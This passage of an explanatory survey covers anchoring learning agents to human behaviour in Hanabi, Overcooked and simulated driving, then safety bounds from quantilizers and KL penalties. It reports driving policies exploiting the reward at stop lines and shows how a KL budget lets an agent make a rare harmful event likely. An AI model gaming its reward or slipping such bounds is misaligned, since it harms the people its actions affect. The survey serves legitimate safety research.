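| All 56 | 14.5 ± 1.5 | 16.7 ± 1.3 | 17.2 ± 1.3 |
| 2 newcomers | 0 | 0 | 10.0 ± 7.1 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 ± 2.7 | 14.8 ± 2.4 | 14.5 ± 2.6 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 ± 2.3 | 19.5 ± 1.6 | 18.5 ± 1.8 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 ± 0.6 | 16.9 ± 2.4 | 19.3 ± 2.1 |

Both programs averaged more than the human experts did with the same group. But piKL3's lead of 0.45 points over the unanchored agent is well within the error, so the trial does not show that piKL3 was better. Most of the lead comes from a single game in which a newcomer scored 20, and without the two newcomers it is 0.1.

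A second trial tested the two programs with experts only, who played up to 20 games each, alternating between the programs, and earned 60 cents per point. They averaged 22.2 points over 113 games with piKL3 and 21.2 over 111 games with the unanchored agent. They got a perfect score in 32 percent of games with piKL3 and 23 percent with the other agent. These differences are suggestive but not significant at the usual level (p = 0.097 and 0.058). The experts also knew which program they were playing with. piKL3 had a stronger human model than the other agent, as well as an anchor and a search that the other agent lacked. The researchers lacked the resources to test these parts separately, so the trials do not measure the effect of the anchor alone.

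### Anchors made from instructions

These methods require hundreds of thousands of recorded games, which few tasks have. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (Hu and Sadigh, 2023) instead derives the anchor from a language model and a written instruction. Its first test is a game in which Alice sees which of five numbered balls are worth picking up, and Bob, who is blindfolded, hears only the numbers she calls. When no good balls are left, Bob should quit. Reinforcement learning can find many codes that work perfectly, but people can't understand most of them. The natural code is for Bob to take the ball Alice names and to quit if she repeats a number.

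The designer writes an instruction such as "Select the same number as Alice". A simple program describes the current situation in words, and the language model estimates how well each action fits the instruction. These estimates become the anchor τ. One version of the method penalizes KL(π‖τ), and another adds λ · log τ(a) to the estimated value of each action, as in piKL3.

For Hanabi, Hu and Sadigh asked the language model whether the agent should make each move, and recorded only whether "yes" was more likely than "no". They gave approved moves a value of 1 and others 0, multiplied these values by a constant β, and converted the results to probabilities. Adding λ · log τ(a) gives every approved move the same bonus, λβ, over every unapproved move. This anchor is far cruder than a cloned player, and the language models of the time could not play Hanabi well. But the agent learns to play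 from the reward, so the anchor only has to favor one convention among several good ones.

Different instructions produced agents that were equally strong but played differently. In games with people, teams did significantly better when the person knew the agent's instruction. So part of the benefit came from telling people the agent's conventions, which need not be the ones they already had. The method needs actions that are easy to describe in words, and Hu and Sadigh give the joint angles of a robot arm as an example of actions that are hard to describe.

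### Coordinating without human data

Before piKL3, Hengyuan Hu led work on two methods that use no human data. Other-play, from 2020, removes arbitrary choices that depend on symmetries in the game. Hanabi's rules treat all colors alike, so a pair of agents could choose either red or blue hints for a special purpose. Other-play relabels the colors differently for the two players during training, so a convention tied to a particular color stops working. The designer has to specify the symmetries in advance.

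Off-belief learning, from 2021, starts from the literal meaning of hints. At the first level, the agent interprets its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, so a red hint means only that the indicated cards are red. At the next level, it interprets them as the moves of a first-level player, who would have had a reason for giving that hint. Because conventions develop in steps from what the rules make obvious, separate training runs are likely to arrive at similar ones, and a person who reasons the same way might too.

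In *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) pursued a similar aim through network design. Their networks process descriptions of actions and observations together, which makes it easier to learn intuitive signals, such as holding up three fingers to mean three objects. The team reports that the resulting agents coordinate with people.

Fictitious co-play relies on a variety of training partners instead. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 self-play agents for Overcooked that differed only in their random seed. They saved each one at the start, middle and end of training, giving 96 partners with different habits and skill levels, and then trained a new agent to cooperate with all of them. When paired with a model trained to imitate human play, the new agent made 10.6 deliveries per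 game, compared with 4.7 for an agent trained with only the fully trained partners. This suggests that learning to work with less skilled partners was important.

In a study with 114 people, this agent scored higher than agents trained by self-play, in a population, or with a partner cloned from human play, and people strongly preferred it. The result supports an explanation Carroll and colleagues had thought unlikely, that the variety of training partners matters more than their resemblance to people. The cloned partner was trained on only half of the five games recorded for each kitchen, though it was about as good as the earlier clones. Strouse and colleagues did not test an agent with a human anchor.

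### How much human data an anchor needs

In 2025, Dizdarević and colleagues compared many of these methods in Hanabi. They collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from another website, whose players follow a documented set of conventions and average about 23 points. To make test partners, they cloned these players and improved the clones by self-play with a penalty on KL(τ‖π). The penalty had a weight of 0.1 to 0.3, and the reward objective had the rest.

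The anchored policies were much more reliable than the clones. In one three-player case, the share of games that scored zero fell from 76 percent to 0.3 percent. Accuracy in predicting human moves dropped by 3 to 8 points. When the researchers removed the penalty and kept the other settings, the policies lost most of their skill early in training and cooperated poorly with both the clones and the anchored policies. Removing the penalty did not cause this early loss of skill under some other settings.

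The researchers kept the test partners on their own server and released only a small part of the data. Entrants can train on 1,000 two-player games and 1,000 three-player games, with some more for validation. The table shows average scores with the test partners. The last column measures how badly each method predicts human moves, so a lower value means the method is closer to human play.

| Method | Two players | Three players | Prediction error, two players |
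|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, fourth level | 21.0 | Not tested | 1.33 |
| Training beside a clone | 19.4 | 11.9 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.0 | 11.6 | 3.52 |
| Other-play | 13.9 | 12.9 | 7.81 |
| Self-play with a human anchor | 12.8 | 14.0 | 0.96 |
| Self-play | 10.2 | 6.3 | 12.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.9 | 14.6 | Not tested |
| Clone | 2.1 | 3.3 | 0.86 |

A thousand games were clearly too few for a good anchor. The two-player clone predicted 46 percent of human moves when it learned from the released games and 67 percent when it learned from the full collection. With the full collection, anchored policies averaged 22.8 points together, but this score is inflated because those policies are also the test partners. These experiments show only that the number of games needed is between 1,000 and 100,000.

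With two players, the same thousand games were more useful for making a training partner than for making an anchor. This may be because the anchored agent practices only with copies of itself, so nothing else in training teaches it human conventions where the clone's predictions are poor. With three players, the games were more useful for making an anchor. The two kinds of agent also had different network designs, so the comparison doesn't establish which use of the data is better.

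Off-belief learning did best with two players and used no human games, which is the strongest result in favor of doing without human data. An earlier comparison by Hu and colleagues favored using it. They report that off-belief learning and a related method scored around 16 with a cloned human, whereas piKL3 and the agent trained against a clone scored about 23. But the higher-scoring agents had learned from 235,000 games and were tested with the same human models they had trained with. Together, the results suggest that large human datasets are worth using, but that a small one is less useful than a good method that needs no human data. The 2025 ranking also needs to be tested with people, because every partner in it was a program trained on the games of a single community.

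### Is a humanlike partner a better one?

Playing like a person is not enough to make an agent a good partner. In the 2025 comparison, the clone predicted human moves best but had the lowest score. In two-player games, the agent trained beside a clone scored almost 7 points more than the anchored agent, even though it chose the human move 25 percent of the time and the anchored agent did so 40 percent of the time.

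In the trials by Hu and colleagues, human experts were worse partners than either program for beginners and intermediate players, but much better for other experts. Those experts mostly follow a few well-known sets of conventions and can recognize which one a partner is using. In Overcooked, the agent trained with a clone also sometimes outscored pairs of people. A partner seems to help when it understands what the other player is doing and acts in ways that player can interpret. A human anchor can help produce such a partner if it models the right group of people at the right skill level.

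In 2021, Ho Chit Siu and colleagues had people play Hanabi with an agent trained with other-play and with SmartBot, a program made of hand-written rules. The scores did not differ significantly, but people preferred SmartBot on nearly every measure of opinion and generally disliked the learned agent. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) likewise reports that people regard rule-based agents as better teammates, although learned agents had become slightly stronger. SmartBot uses common human conventions, according to *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025). People may have preferred it because it played in a humanlike way, or because its fixed rules made it consistent. People can also prefer an agent that learned nothing from human games, as fictitious co-play shows.

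Recent trials measure more than the score. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) had 73 people play Overcooked with six kinds of agent and rate separately whether each was humanlike, consistent, frustrating or in the way. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops questionnaires about cooperation using a study in which 94 people played Hanabi with a person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) counted collisions per delivery in an Overcooked study with 40 people and asked players how smoothly they had worked together. Human-agent teams generally scored lower than teams of two agents, which the paper attributes to differences in people's experience with the game.

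Changes in what people do also don't always show up in the score. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) found that people who played Overcooked with an agent tended to deliver the dishes and leave the onions to the agent, with no visible effect on the team's score.

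## Driving agents held near human driving, from 2022

Drivers' goals are more aligned than those of Diplomacy players but less aligned than those of Overcooked players, because drivers have different destinations but all want to avoid a crash. They do so largely by following shared customs about lanes, gaps and whose turn it is to go. A driving agent therefore has the same reason as a Diplomacy agent to stay close to human behavior, and its mistakes can injure people.

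### Why imitation and reward each fall short

Companies that develop self-driving cars have enormous records of human driving, so cloning was an obvious first approach. But Waymo (2018), Alphabet's self-driving company, concluded in a blog post that imitating a large number of expert demonstrations was not enough to produce a capable and reliable driver. Good drivers, like other skilled demonstrators, provide few examples of how to get out of danger. Cloning also has no explicit measure of harm, so a path that scrapes a parked car is almost as good an imitation of the human path as one that clears the car by a few centimeters.

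A simulator can give a reinforcement learning agent as many crashes as it needs to learn from, but the designer has to write the reward. In self-play, agents may also learn conventions incompatible with people's, as in Diplomacy. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, add that cars trained only with copies of themselves may drive much closer together than human reaction times allow, which can be safe among those cars but still cause crashes with human drivers.

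### Imitation plus a safety reward

In 2022, Waymo researchers and their colleagues trained one policy on both objectives. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, maximize

expected total reward + λ · (average of log π(a|s) over the recorded actions).

The second term is behavioral cloning. As in Lerer and Peysakhovich's method, it has the same effect as a KL(τ‖π) penalty but doesn't need a separate anchor model. In situations unlike any in the records, the reward dominates. The algorithm, BC-SAC, adds the cloning term to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that also rewards randomness. It makes eight reward updates for every imitation update.

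The reward covers only safety. It is zero until the car comes within a meter of another vehicle or the road's edge, and then falls as the car gets closer. The agent has to learn from the human drivers to make progress, drive comfortably and obey traffic rules.

The data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. A separate network rated each segment's difficulty by predicting whether one of Waymo's planners would crash or nearly crash there. The researchers tested their agents by log replay, in which the agent drives one car while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. A run failed if the car hit something or left the road. The table shows failure rates in percent for agents trained on the hardest 10 percent of segments. MGAIL is a stronger form of imitation that trains the agent in the simulator until a second network cannot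 tell its driving from the recordings.

| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | Full test set | Distance covered, % of human's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 5.8 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 98 |
| MGAIL | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 97 |
| SAC, reward only | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 5.6 | 71 |
| BC-SAC, both | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 88 |

In the hardest segments, BC-SAC failed 38 percent less often than MGAIL and 40 percent less often than SAC. On the full test set, however, MGAIL failed slightly less often than BC-SAC. The reward was most useful where human examples were scarce. (The three harder sets came from a different period than the full test set, which may explain why every method did worse on the full set than on the hardest half.)

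BC-SAC also covered less distance than the imitators. An agent that loses reward only for danger can avoid danger by slowing down, and the cloning term only partly prevented this. A small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without greatly increasing failures, but a large reward made the driving less safe. Without any cloning term, SAC was even slower, and it swerved and accelerated abruptly. In one example, it slowed down in an intersection and another car hit it from behind.

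Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of each of the two best methods. MGAIL clipped an object while passing it 16 times and left the road 8 times, compared with 8 and 2 for BC-SAC. But in 15 of BC-SAC's failures and 6 of MGAIL's, a recorded vehicle ran into the agent's car because the car was no longer where the original driver had been. The researchers had expected this weakness of log replay and used short segments to limit it. They also note that the cloning term keeps the car near the recorded path, where the replayed traffic still makes sense.

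### Human-regularized PPO

BC-SAC learned among recorded cars. Cornelisse and Vinitsky put the anchor into self-play instead, with one policy driving every car in the scene. Their method, human-regularized PPO (HR-PPO), minimizes

(1 − λ) · (the ordinary PPO loss) + λ · KL(τ‖π),

with λ = 0.06. The only reward is 1 for reaching a given destination within eight seconds. The simulator removes cars that crash or leave the road, so they lose the chance to earn it.

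The anchor τ was cloned from 30 minutes of driving in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of nine-second traffic recordings. The researchers cloned only the drivers of the recording vehicles, because the sensors measured the positions of surrounding cars less accurately. They then trained the agents in 200 scenes for 140 million steps, which took about five days on one graphics processor.

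They measured how humanlike the driving was by comparing each car's position, speed, acceleration and steering with those of the person who drove the same route. The table gives results for the 200 training scenes. The position error is useful only for comparing the agents, because the published formula does not give an average distance in meters.

| | Clone | HR-PPO | PPO without an anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
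| Position error, self-play | 0.31 | 0.54 | 1.32 |
| Speed error, self-play | 0.84 | 1.82 | 5.07 |
| Destination reached, self-play | 50.2% | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| Collisions, self-play | 14.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Destination reached, log replay | 51.7% | 83.8% | 72.8% |
| Collisions, log replay | 12.0% | 10.1% | 24.2% |

In these runs the anchor made self-play driving much more humanlike with almost no loss of performance. In a check with ten random seeds on 50 scenes, however, HR-PPO cars reached their destinations 91.1 percent of the time on average, against 93.6 percent without the anchor, and collided in 5.0 percent of cases instead of 3.3. Their results also varied more between seeds. The anchor thus made performance modestly worse among copies of the same agent, and helped mainly when the agent drove among recorded people.

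That benefit was greatest where cars' paths crossed. About 73 percent of the recorded cars never cross another car's path, so overall averages understate the coordination problem. Among cars that crossed at least one path, those driven by PPO without an anchor collided 40 to 65 percent of the time in log replay. HR-PPO's collision rate stayed within about 5 to 8 percentage points of its self-play rate, regardless of how many paths crossed. The researchers watched 50 scenes and attributed the improvement to a driving style closer to the recordings and to larger gaps between cars.

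Neither agent was nearly good enough to drive on a real road. In 10,000 unseen scenes with log replay, HR-PPO collided 14.7 percent of the time and PPO 27.3 percent. Both had trained in only 200 scenes and were still improving when training stopped.

The anchor also drove poorly, and the agents corrected many of its errors. Cornelisse and Vinitsky had to infer steering and acceleration from recorded positions and round them to one of 651 combinations. When they replayed these human actions in the simulator, cars left the road more than 12 percent of the time, compared with 2 to 4 percent for HR-PPO cars in self-play. But the agents' off-road rate rose with λ, so they copied some of the errors.

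### SPACeR and a large traffic model

*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) replaced the small clone with a traffic model trained on the full Waymo dataset of about 500,000 scenes. The model, CAT-K, is a version of the earlier SMART model with further training in simulation. It predicts each road user's next movement by choosing from 200 short path segments, much as a language model chooses a token. Its input covers the whole scene, while each agent's input covers only what is within 50 meters. The agent chooses from the same 200 segments, so SPACER can calculate the KL divergence exactly, even in situations that no recording contains.

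SPACeR uses this anchor in two ways. It adds a multiple of log τ(a) to the reward for each action a, and it penalizes KL(π‖τ). The two terms look similar, but they have different optima, because

average of log τ(a) over the agent's actions = −KL(π‖τ) − H(π),

where H is the policy's entropy. Rewarding likelihood therefore also penalizes randomness. If people take three actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, an agent earns the most likelihood reward by always taking the first, whereas it minimizes the divergence by copying all three proportions. On a road, the likelihood reward alone would push every driver toward the most common choice.

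To measure the result, Chang and colleagues used the realism score from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC), a benchmark for simulated traffic. The agents drive each eight-second scene 32 times. For a feature such as speed or distance to the nearest object, the 32 runs give a distribution, and the benchmark checks how probable the recorded human's value is under it. The score for one road user and one feature is

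exp( average over time of log p(the human's value) ).

The composite score combines several such features into a number between 0 and 1. Even a perfect model of people would score below 1, as it would on move-prediction accuracy in chess.

| Agent | Realism, composite | Realism, speed and acceleration | Distance from human path | Scenes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without an anchor | 0.710 | 0.327 | 12.7 | 212 |
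| HR-PPO | 0.716 | 0.341 | 12.3 | 212 |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | 0.411 | 4.1 | 212 |
| SMART | 0.720 | 0.450 | 1.8 | 22.5 |
| CAT-K | 0.766 | 0.490 | 1.5 | 22.5 |

SPACeR drove more like humans than other self-play agents did, but it did not match its anchor. It has about 65,000 parameters, compared with 3.2 million for CAT-K, and simulates traffic more than nine times as fast, which matters to a company that wants to test its cars against millions of simulated drivers. Chang and colleagues also report fewer collisions and off-road events than with the imitation models.

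The KL penalty accounted for most of the gain. Adding only the likelihood reward to the task reward left realism at 0.69, about where it was without an anchor, while adding only the penalty raised it to 0.73. With the penalty, the agents did slightly better without the reward for reaching a destination. For simulated pedestrians and cyclists, removing the penalty lowered realism from 0.73 to 0.61.

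The anchor did not have to be very good. An agent anchored to a traffic model with 0.3 million parameters and a realism of only 0.64 still scored 0.73. A bigger problem may be that clones make unstable anchors. When Chang and colleagues retrained HR-PPO with a clone of the full dataset, penalty strengths above 0.01 destabilized training, whereas a strength of 1 was workable with the traffic model. With the original steering and acceleration actions, they also had to set a minimum for the clone's probabilities.

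Chang and colleagues document faults in the realism score, which measures likeness to a particular recording, including its errors. In one scene, the recorded driver turned into a parking lot, while the SPACeR car continued legally along the road and got a low score for its use of the map. In other scenes, sensor noise made recorded cars appear to collide, and agents lost points for not colliding.

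### Thirty minutes of human data and 63 years of self-play

Simulated driving is now much easier to obtain for training than recordings of human driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured how much human data an anchor needs. They trained behavior clones on 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of driving from the Waymo dataset, then trained an agent with each clone as a fixed anchor.

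The reward was 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, with no terms for comfort, speed or traffic rules. The penalty was λ · KL(τ‖π), with λ = 0.075, computed in the situations that the agent reached during self-play. This order of the divergence avoids an enormous penalty when an agent makes an emergency maneuver to which the clone assigns almost no probability. The same policy controlled every car, cyclist and pedestrian. In SPACeR's main experiments, by contrast, pedestrians and cyclists had followed their recordings during training, so it is hard to tell how much those agents learned from the anchor and how much from the recorded people around them.

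Each agent trained for 20 billion steps of a tenth of a second, or about 63 years of driving. This took 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor, whereas HR-PPO took five days for less than a hundredth as many steps.

The researchers tested the best agent at each amount of data in 10,000 unseen scenes with log replay. They counted at-fault collisions separately because a replayed car can drive into a stationary agent from behind. An agent was at fault if it was moving toward the other road user and that road user was in front of it. The figures are percentages of scenes, and the at-fault rates for the self-play agents have margins of 0.2 to 0.5 points.

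| Agent | Human data for imitation | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Reached the destination safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no anchor | None | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 96.7 |
| Self-play with an anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 94.1 |
| Self-play with an anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 96.8 |
| Self-play with an anchor | 3 hours | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 97.3 |
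| Self-play with an anchor | 30 hours | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 97.6 |
| SMART, imitation only | 30 minutes | 12.5 | 17.9 | 16.8 | 37.9 |
| SMART, imitation only | 52 days | 1.6 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 65.4 |

With 30 minutes of data, the anchored agent caused a third as many collisions as the unanchored one and fewer than half as many as the imitation model trained on the full dataset. The last column is a less fair test of SMART because SMART predicts traffic and does not receive a destination.

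Every anchor also raised the off-road rate, in each case to nearly double or more. With 30 minutes of data, the increase offset the drop in collisions, so the agent completed almost exactly the same share of scenes safely as the agent without an anchor. Errors in the recordings may explain some of these off-road events, because the recorded human paths also left the road in about 1 percent of scenes when replayed in the simulator.

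Subtracting at-fault collisions from all collisions shows how often others ran into the agent. This rate was 0.6 percent without an anchor, 2.5 percent with the 10-minute anchor and 1.3 percent with the 30-minute one, and it returned to 0.6 percent only with 30 hours of data. The 10-minute agent therefore had more collisions in total than the agent with no human data, even though it caused fewer. Its anchor, the 10-minute clone, predicted human driving poorly. On unseen human driving, the average −log τ of the person's action was 15.7 for this clone, 5.3 for the 30-minute clone and 1.3 for the 30-hour one, so the smallest clone often gave very low probability to what the person did.

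Anchoring also made the remaining collisions milder. Cornelisse and colleagues estimated how much each impact would change the speed of the agent's car, which is a good predictor of injury. The change exceeded 15 miles per hour in 23.3 percent of 213 at-fault collisions without an anchor, and in 2.0 percent of 62 with one.

The main reason is probably that the anchored cars were slower. A discount factor of 0.99 per step makes an agent hurry, since a reward of 1 is worth 0.68 at step 38, the average episode length without the anchor, and 0.53 at step 64, the average with it. People usually want to arrive on time rather than as early as possible, and the anchor gave the cars some of this preference without a term for it in the reward. Anchored cars also yielded more at intersections, kept larger gaps and cut in less. Their average distance ahead of or behind the human driver was 5.6 meters,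 down from 13.3 without the anchor.

The realism score rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data and did not improve with more. SMART scored 0.755 but caused more collisions, so a more realistic agent is not always safer. The anchored agents also drove much better than their anchors. The 30-minute clone alone completed only 37 percent of scenes safely.

The agents also relied on recorded traffic beyond the 30 minutes they imitated. Every training scene took its road map, starting positions and destinations from the Waymo dataset, and more variety in these greatly lowered the at-fault rate. With the same 30-minute anchor, the rate was 14 percent for an agent trained in 10 scenes and 0.7 percent for one trained in 50,000. Those 50,000 scenes come from 125 hours of recordings, although the agents did not imitate the driving in most of them. Maps and starting positions are easier to obtain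 than good demonstrations, but they still come from real roads.

In the 200 test scenes with the most crossing paths, the 30-minute agent lost nearly all of its advantage over imitation. It caused collisions in 2.6 percent of runs, compared with 2.7 percent for fully trained SMART and 4.9 percent for the agent without an anchor. Cornelisse and colleagues write that the agents kept the same margins over both alternatives in these scenes, but their figures for SMART do not match this claim. They suggest that most training scenes involved too little interaction for the agents to practice difficult coordination.

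### GIGAFLOW and self-play without human data

Designers can also try to write human customs into the reward. GIGAFLOW, which Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues presented in 2025, learned to drive by self-play with no human driving data. Cornelisse and colleagues count nine individually tuned terms in its reward. GIGAFLOW also randomly varied the simulation, for example by making some road users unable to see others, which encourages caution. According to *SHRED* (2026), a paper on another self-play method without demonstrations, GIGAFLOW used one policy for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists and varied their behavior mainly through settings given to that policy.

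A reward of this kind makes the designer's assumptions explicit. If the cars follow too closely, the designer can increase the penalty for it. An anchor takes less work and can teach the agent customs that nobody has thought to write down, but it also passes on bad habits and recording errors. The 2026 study does not show which is better, because its agent without an anchor had the simple reward without GIGAFLOW's tuned terms.

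A later attempt to build on GIGAFLOW shows how hard the tuning is. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the researchers hope eventually to use them in real traffic. The cars almost always turned from the correct lane and negotiated intersections without collisions. But they exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs and relied too much on other cars to cooperate. They also did worse than GIGAFLOW on two standard benchmarks.

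### Toward real vehicles

Planners for real cars can combine imitation and reward without an explicit penalty. Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues (2024) at Nuro, a self-driving company, proposed one way to do this in *CIMRL*, for much the same reasons as Waymo's researchers.

More recent work addresses two practical obstacles. The first is that a real car has to drive from camera images, whereas most of the agents above receive exact positions and speeds. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) applies self-play to policies that drive directly from images. Training such large networks with reinforcement learning would take too much experience, so the method uses DAgger, in which the learner drives and an expert policy provides the action to copy in each situation the learner reaches. The learner is still imitating, but self-play supplies dangerous encounters that hardly ever occur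 in human records. The second obstacle is that driving customs and roads differ between cities. Cornelisse and colleagues cite work in which anchored self-play adapted a policy to a new city using its road maps and traffic positions, without demonstrations from that city.

### What log replay cannot show

Most of the evidence for anchored driving comes from log replay, in which other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the agent does. This favors agents that stay near the recorded path, because those movements were reactions to the original driver's position at each moment. If an equally safe agent arrives two seconds earlier than the original driver did, a driver who would have braked in reality may hit it. Some of the anchor's measured benefit may therefore come from fitting the recording rather than from modeling human behavior well.

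The at-fault rule removes some of these collisions, but it also misses real mistakes. If an agent pulls out in front of a fast car and is hit from the side or behind, the collision does not count as the agent's fault, because the other car was not in front of it. The rule can also count a collision as the agent's fault when a replayed car cut in so abruptly that no driver could have stopped. The total collision rate includes the mistakes that the rule misses, but also collisions that the agent did not cause, so it helps to read the two rates together.

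Other problems cannot appear in log replay. Two polite drivers can each wait indefinitely for the other, but a recorded driver never waits for the agent. A hesitant car can provoke people behind it into overtaking dangerously, and people may learn to take advantage of a car that always yields. Recordings of nine or ten seconds are also too short for many of these effects to develop.

Agents can specialize in replayed traffic, so a very low collision rate in log replay does not guarantee good driving among drivers who respond to them. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some agents directly among recorded drivers. These agents caused collisions in only 0.2 to 0.3 percent of log-replay scenes, a lower rate than any anchored self-play agent, but in 0.8 to 1.2 percent of scenes where copies of the agent drove every vehicle.

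One alternative is to simulate drivers that react. Cornelisse and colleagues also tested their agents in the 200 difficult scenes with cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. The at-fault rate was 3.8 percent without an anchor, 2.8 percent with 30 minutes of data, 3.6 percent with 3 hours and 2.2 percent with 30 hours. Each figure has a margin of about 0.4 points. The anchor still seems to help, but inconsistently and less than in log replay of the same scenes. But these reactive cars follow a simple rule and are not much like people either.

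Chang and colleagues used SPACeR agents as the surrounding traffic in tests of 38 driving planners. The planners' scores agreed less with their log-replay scores than they did with CAT-K traffic, which the researchers took as a sign that SPACeR's drivers react more realistically. But log replay is a flawed test, and lower agreement with it could also mean that the new traffic is unrealistic in a different way. Researchers would need to know how the planners perform among people to tell which explanation is right. Cornelisse and Vinitsky suggest having people drive alongside the agents in virtual reality, which would test the agents' reactions without putting anyone at risk.

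## Whether closeness to an imitation of humans guarantees safety

In simulation, anchored cars caused fewer collisions than unanchored ones, but a low average rate is weak evidence about rare disasters. A guarantee would have to cover harms that the designers never tested for or imagined. The usual argument for such a guarantee is that people almost never do certain terrible things, so an agent whose behavior stays close to theirs will almost never do them either. Whether this follows depends on how the designer measures closeness and whether the anchor is people's actual behavior or a model of it.

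Earlier sections used τ for the anchor. In this section, τ is the policy that trusted people actually follow, β is the learned imitation that serves as the anchor, and π is still the agent's policy.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which has a simple guarantee. It ranks actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction q of trusted behavior. In the first section's example, people choose three actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the rewards are 0, 1 and 2. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 takes the second and third actions half the time each. With q = 1 it copies people, and as q approaches zero it becomes an ordinary maximizer.

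No action's probability can rise above τ(a)/q, because the quantilizer only discards the lower-ranked behavior and rescales the rest. If c(a) is the harm that action a does, and harm is never negative, then

Σ π(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ τ(a) · c(a).

The agent's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the people it samples from. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives as examples a tenfold limit for q = 0.1 and a hundredfold limit for q = 0.01. The designers don't need to know what the harm is, since the inequality holds for every c. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with this guarantee earns more expected reward. If a strategy gave some action more than τ(a)/q, all the harm might lie in that action and the bound would fail. The agent therefore does best by giving the highest-ranked actions exactly τ(a)/q.

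The bound can still be too loose to be useful. If people cause some accident once in a thousand attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may cause it once in ten. Repeated decisions weaken the bound further. Suppose people buy or sell a share each minute with equal probability, and an agent quantilizes each trade separately with q = 0.5. Each choice becomes at most twice as likely, but the probability of a particular sequence of twenty trades can rise from about one in a million to one. That matters if the harm depends on the whole sequence. Quantilizing whole sequences limits the increase to a factor of 1/q again, but then the agent gains little reward per decision.

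The assumption that hidden effects are only harmful also matters. The LessWrong essay *when to use quantilization* examines what happens without it. If the hidden losses can't exceed a known limit, maximizing the reward may be better. If hidden benefits and hidden harms can both be unlimited, only exact imitation keeps a guarantee. For example, if people's ordinary actions do 5 units of hidden harm and 5 of hidden good, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could do 50 units of the harm and none of the good.

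*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how to choose an acceptable level of risk. Lowering q seems to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly without warning. A quantilizer also has no special reason to build successors that quantilize. MIRI replied to a related worry that a quantilizer will avoid delegating to a maximizer if such delegation is very unlikely under the trusted distribution.

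### What a KL budget permits

A KL budget limits the average logarithm of the ratio π/τ, not the ratio itself. The difference is large for rare events. Suppose people cause some event with probability one in a million, and an agent has a budget of 10 nats measured from the people themselves. If the agent causes the event 76 percent of the time and otherwise behaves as people do when they don't cause it, its divergence is

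0.76 · log(0.76/0.000001) + 0.24 · log(0.24/0.999999) ≈ 10.29 − 0.34 = 9.95 nats.

This is within the budget. A quantilizer with q = 1/22,026 also diverges by at most 10 nats, since log 22,026 ≈ 10, but it can raise the event's probability to at most 2.2 percent.

A fixed penalty on KL(π‖τ) protects better than a budget if rewards are bounded and training finds the true optimum. By the formula in the first section, no action then becomes more than exp(D/λ) times as likely as it is under the anchor, where D is the range of the total reward over an episode. With D = 1 and λ = 0.1, this factor is again 22,026. Doubling the length of a task can double D, which squares the factor.

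### A model of people in place of people

All these calculations assume an anchor that matches the trusted people exactly. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the anchor is a learned imitation. Behavioral cloning aims for a small KL(τ‖β), and the penalty keeps KL(π‖β) small. Neither condition limits KL(π‖τ), the agent's divergence from the people.

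For example, suppose people never take some action and the imitation gives it a probability of 1 percent. KL(τ‖β) is then only 0.01 nats, which is an excellent fit. An agent that copies the imitation exactly has a KL(π‖β) of zero, but it takes the action 1 percent of the time, so KL(π‖τ) is infinite. If KL(π‖β) is allowed to reach 4.6 nats, the agent can take the action every time.

Better training would shrink the 1 percent in situations that the data cover, but Cohen and colleagues argue that even an ideal learner has to leave such gaps in new situations. Their ideal learner is Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian prediction that uses every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of the data. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more. Each observation reduces the weight of programs that predicted it poorly. The imitation β is the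 weighted average of all the programs' predictions of what people will do next.

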